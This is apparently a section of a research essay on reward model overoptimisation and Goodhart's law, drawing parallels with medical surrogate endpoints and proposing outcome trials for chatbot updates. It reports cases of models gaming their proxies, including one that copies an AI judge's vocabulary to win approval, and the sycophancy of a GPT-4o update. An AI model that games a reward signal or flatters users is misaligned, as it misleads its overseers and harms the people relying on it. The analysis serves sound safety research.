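Developers commonly try to prevent such failures by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. A model can then get a very high average reward by very rarely producing a response with an extreme score, without becoming more useful. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true benefit, relaxing the penalty can increase the benefit without limit.

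To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But the reward models were small, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors in real reward models are probably not independent of the true benefit. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, but they also construct a heavy-tailed example in which overoptimisation occurs.

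### When further training makes things worse

Reversals can also happen without rare, extreme errors, if optimising the proxy does harm that grows faster than the benefit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this happens in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using human raters throughout would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in their place. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and checked how the gold model scored the results.

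They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the chatbot, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the new model gives, we can ask how many times likelier that response has become than it was under the original model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that number. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-*n* results fitted a simple curve:

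gold score gained = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at *d* = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5. It falls to zero at *d* = 10, and beyond that the chatbot is worse than when it started. For reinforcement learning, the second *d* in the formula becomes log *d*, so the decline is more gradual.

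Those values of α and β are only illustrative, since best-of-*n* would need about 200 billion responses to reach *d* = 5. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, where *d* is about 2.4. They then tested it on up to 60,000 responses, where *d* is about 3.2, and it predicted the gold scores well.

Improving the proxy reward model helped. β fell smoothly as the model grew, and more training data also raised gold scores. But penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning did no better than stopping early, because it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

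Gao and colleagues relate these results to four kinds of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018, each of which has a medical counterpart:

- **Regressional:** optimisation partly selects for noise, as when an early trial exaggerates a drug's effect.
- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which it was a good guide, as when fluoride made bones denser but weaker.
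- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, as was probably the case with HDL cholesterol.
- **Adversarial:** the system being optimised manipulates the proxy. Drugs can't do this on purpose, though a company selling one might.

Gao and colleagues think the extremal kind caused most of the decline in their experiment. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers that are far too long. They did not expect the adversarial kind, because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were.

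### What later experiments found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It treated GPT-4's judgement of which response was better as the true outcome. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when a model's reward came from a checklist of criteria. On a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. A developer watching only the proxy would have thought the model was still improving at step 600.

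The curve doesn't always have this shape. A reward model that scores every response ten points too high still ranks them correctly, so optimising its score does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality could also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. Wahi also reports that an automated change to a model's instructions raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

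*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on fixed tests than those that answered immediately, but chatbots trained against the reasoning models usually turned out worse. This closely parallels the medical distinction between individual-level and trial-level association. A developer can't choose a reward model by its accuracy on existing responses alone, just as a regulator can't accept a surrogate just because it predicts which patients will do well.

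Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh ratings as the chatbot changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but with diminishing returns.

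None of these experiments measured long-term benefit to people. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gold model stood in for a human rater, so the experiment tested how well a reward model predicts immediate judgements. They acknowledge that this setup doesn't capture any gap between those judgements and what people really want. RLHF in effect relies on two surrogates, since the reward model stands in for a person's rating and the rating stands in for the later benefit.

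Suppose the reward model's score correlates at 0.8 with human ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.5 with long-term benefit. If all three are normally distributed and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the score correlates at 0.4 with long-term benefit, and choosing the highest-scoring of 100 responses raises long-term benefit by about one standard deviation on average. A perfect reward model would raise the correlation only to 0.5. Research on overoptimisation has concentrated on the reward model, probably because its errors are much easier to measure, but in this example most of the lost correlation comes from the ratings.

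### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy may be accurate about everything it measures but omit other things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. A system maximises a score that depends on only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could still raise its score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to a measured one.

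They illustrate this with a platform that recommends content. Its designer wants to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system maximises a score that includes only the first two. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the platform starts at 3 on each measured attribute and 6.4 on each omitted one, a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources to the measured attributes, the total first rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, if no attribute can go below zero.

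Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a general condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited harm, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because there may be a limit to how far the omitted attributes can fall. If the platform had started at 3 on all four attributes, its total would have risen from 12 to 14.1 despite the flawed score. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get overall, and proxies can clearly fail in those cases too.

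Neth instead asks whether completely losing an attribute the proxy omits would leave us worse off than we are now, whatever we gained in return. If so, maximising the proxy must eventually do harm. The platform that starts at 18.8 meets this condition, because its total can't exceed about 17.3 without any diversity. This test seems more useful for a chatbot. If no amount of pleasantness could make up for losing all accuracy, for instance, then fully maximising a score that ignores accuracy will eventually do harm.

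Both results describe only what happens at a perfect score, and real training stops long before that. They don't show how soon the harm begins. A poorly trained chatbot can become more pleasant and more accurate at the same time, so it may improve at both for a long while before it has to sacrifice one for the other.

The natural remedy is to stop when things start getting worse and then choose a better proxy. Neth considers this strategy plausible but points out that it requires knowing whether things are getting worse, which is hard if the effects are delayed. By the time developers saw a decline, they might have trained several more versions on the same proxy.

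### Where AI is better and worse placed than medicine

A chatbot can change what the person rating it believes or wants, whereas a drug can't change how a laboratory measures a patient's cholesterol. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore argue that testing an algorithm on a fixed set of data is inadequate if the algorithm will influence its users. Medicine has a milder version of this problem when patients and doctors know who is taking which drug. Blinding often solves it there, but nobody can hide a chatbot's words from the person reading them.

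Medicine also has the advantage of a stable treatment. A tablet of flecainide contains the same molecule today as in 1986, so the results of CAST still apply. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. By the time a six-month trial of one version ended, the company would probably have replaced it twice. The trial's results would still be useful if later versions behaved similarly, but someone would have to show that they did.

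AI researchers also have far fewer outcome trials to learn from. Cardiologists could pool 48 randomised trials of lowering blood pressure. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research on how chatbots change people over time, describes five controlled studies lasting three to 12 weeks. They covered loneliness, dependence, companionship and the effects of sycophancy, among other things. Because the studies differed in both treatment and outcome, researchers can't combine them to estimate how well short-term ratings predict long-term benefit. The paper adds that people drop out of long studies, and that those who know researchers are recording them may behave differently.

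A chatbot's uses are also more varied than a drug's. A blood pressure drug has a few main outcomes that nearly everyone agrees on. The same chatbot may help one person write code and another decide whether to leave a marriage, and a rating that works well for judging the quality of the code may be a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

AI developers have several advantages over drug companies. They can randomise millions of users at almost no cost, and they have a record of every conversation. They can also train several versions of a model that differ in only one respect, while a chemist can't make a copy of torcetrapib that lacks its effect on aldosterone but is otherwise identical. And they can measure how much training has changed a model before anyone uses it.

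AI developers can undo a mistake much faster than drug regulators can. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, while the FDA took three years to withdraw bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer. But a rollback helps only after someone notices the problem, and it doesn't reverse decisions people have already made on bad advice. Model updates also spread much faster than drugs. Encainide and flecainide took a few years to reach about 200,000 Americans, while the faulty GPT-4o update rolled out in two days to a user base in the hundreds of millions.

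On balance, developers have more reason than doctors to distrust their fast proxies, but they could test them far more cheaply.

### Outcome trials for model updates

Developers could adapt several of medicine's safeguards. The designs and cost estimates that follow are extrapolations from medical practice, not an established method in AI.

The most direct safeguard is an outcome trial. A developer releasing an update could keep a small random group of users on the old version and survey users of both versions for six months. In the UK trial of personal advice, about 7% of participants developed clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. To detect an increase from 7% to 8% reliably, a developer would need about 11,000 people in each group. Paying each of them $50 to complete several surveys would cost $1.1 million, which is a small sum for a large AI company and far less than most late-stage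 drug trials cost.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because a developer that releases an update every ten weeks can't wait for a six-month trial of each one. It could instead test a feature of its training, such as a reward signal based on thumbs-up ratings, by maintaining two lines of models that differ only in that feature and keeping each user on the same line through successive updates. The developer would have to train and run two versions of every update. Some participants would also use other companies' chatbots, which would hide part of the difference between the two lines, much as crossover does in cancer trials.

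Sigerson and colleagues found that at least seven online platforms run some experiments on single features for three months or more, so experiments of that length are commercially feasible. They say chatbots may face a problem similar to the platforms', but their examples come from services such as search, social media and travel booking. OpenAI's 2025 account of how it reviews updates describes small A/B tests and expert checks but doesn't mention following users for months.

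### Validating each kind of change

A surrogate endpoint can be a good guide to benefit for one class of drug but not for another. Similarly, immediate ratings might be a good guide to the long-term effects of clearer formatting but a poor guide to those of a warmer personality. A developer could sort its updates into classes, such as changes to tone, memory or factual accuracy, and check within each class whether larger gains in ratings led to larger long-term benefits.

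Drug researchers have to wait for companies to run enough trials, but an AI developer could run the trials it needs. For example, it could train 20 versions of a model, each with a different weight on user approval, and randomly assign 6,300 people to each version, or 126,000 in total. Each version would give one point on a graph of long-term effects against short-term ones. The participants would need to give informed consent, because the developer would expect some versions to be worse for them.

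Validating a proxy for one class of change at a time would miss failures that arise only when changes are combined, as may have happened with GPT-4o, so a developer would also have to test the combined update. Few online platforms have run enough long experiments to validate their proxies by class, and chatbot developers have had less time to run them.

### Limits on proxy gains

The surrogate threshold effect sets a minimum gain in the surrogate. An AI developer would also need a maximum, because a very large gain in the proxy may be a sign of overoptimisation.

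*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) describes the closest existing method. A developer has several people rate each of a few hundred responses, then uses the ratings to estimate how strongly the proxy tracks human judgement and whether the benefit of selecting high-scoring responses is already levelling off. From these estimates, the developer can forecast how much human ratings will improve for a given amount of optimisation. In tests on summaries, translations and stories, these forecasts were more accurate than those from simpler methods, such as assuming that the benefit doesn't level off.

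The method needs few resources, but it covers only very gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues tested it up to a KL divergence of 0.10, while even choosing the better of two responses gives 0.19 by the formula above. When they trained a model instead of just reweighting existing responses, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation implied. Because the method predicts human ratings, it can't show whether those ratings are a good guide to later well-being.

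Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a fixed limit on optimisation. They also argue that unlimited optimisation would probably lead to an irreversible loss of human control, a claim that requires much stronger assumptions about how future systems will behave. But one can accept the case for caution without that forecast. In the curve *d*(α − β*d*) with α = 1, suppose a developer doesn't know whether β is 0.1 or 0.2. Stopping at *d* = 2.5 is safer than continuing to *d* = 5, because it gets the whole possible gain if β is 0.2 and three-quarters of it if β is 0.1, while continuing gets the whole gain if β is 0.1 but nothing if β is 0.2.

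Many developers already limit how far a model moves from the original during training, usually with a KL penalty. But distance is only a rough guide to danger. Wahi points out that a small change can exploit a flaw the original model was already close to, and that a large change may be harmless if the proxy remains accurate. To work like a threshold in medicine, the limit would have to be based on evidence about what happened to users at different distances.

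### Separate measures of harm

Drug trials record deaths and side effects even when the main endpoint is a surrogate. A developer could likewise track dependence, false beliefs and loneliness alongside ratings. Mitchell and colleagues list established questionnaires for many such outcomes, including some designed for chatbot users. They also discuss estimating the answers from people's conversations, which would be much cheaper, but warn that such estimates are unreliable without careful validation.

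These measures should stay out of the reward signal. Once a developer trains a model to do well on a test of user dependence, the test becomes another proxy, and a good result no longer shows that users are safe. Developers would also have to decide in advance which results would stop a release, because with 20 independent measures of harm and a 5% false alarm rate for each, a harmless update would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time.

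OpenAI has adopted part of this safeguard. Before the GPT-4o incident, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its measures of false statements and deception more to track progress. In May 2025 it promised to treat deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good, and said it was adding tests for sycophancy. These tests measure the model's behaviour before release, so they can catch flattery but not a gradual effect on its users.

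### Deadlines and withdrawal

A developer could release an update on terms similar to accelerated approval, with an outcome trial already underway and a deadline for its results. The developer would withdraw the update if the trial showed harm or was unfinished by the deadline. The European system is probably the better model, because a conditional authorisation lapses unless regulators renew it.

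If the company went back to the old model after a year, users would lose every other improvement made since, so it would usually make more sense to withdraw the reward signal or feature in question and retrain the current model without it. The company would need good enough records to do this, and it would sometimes remove a useful feature because a trial had been too small or too slow.

OpenAI's 2025 commitments cover decisions before a launch and set no deadline for evidence of long-term benefit. The company can also change them. Even the FDA, which can force a drug off the market, has often let drugmakers miss deadlines. A developer that sets its own deadline has more reason to extend it, especially if the change it launched has made the product more popular. The deadline would be more credible if an outside body held the trial data and published the result.
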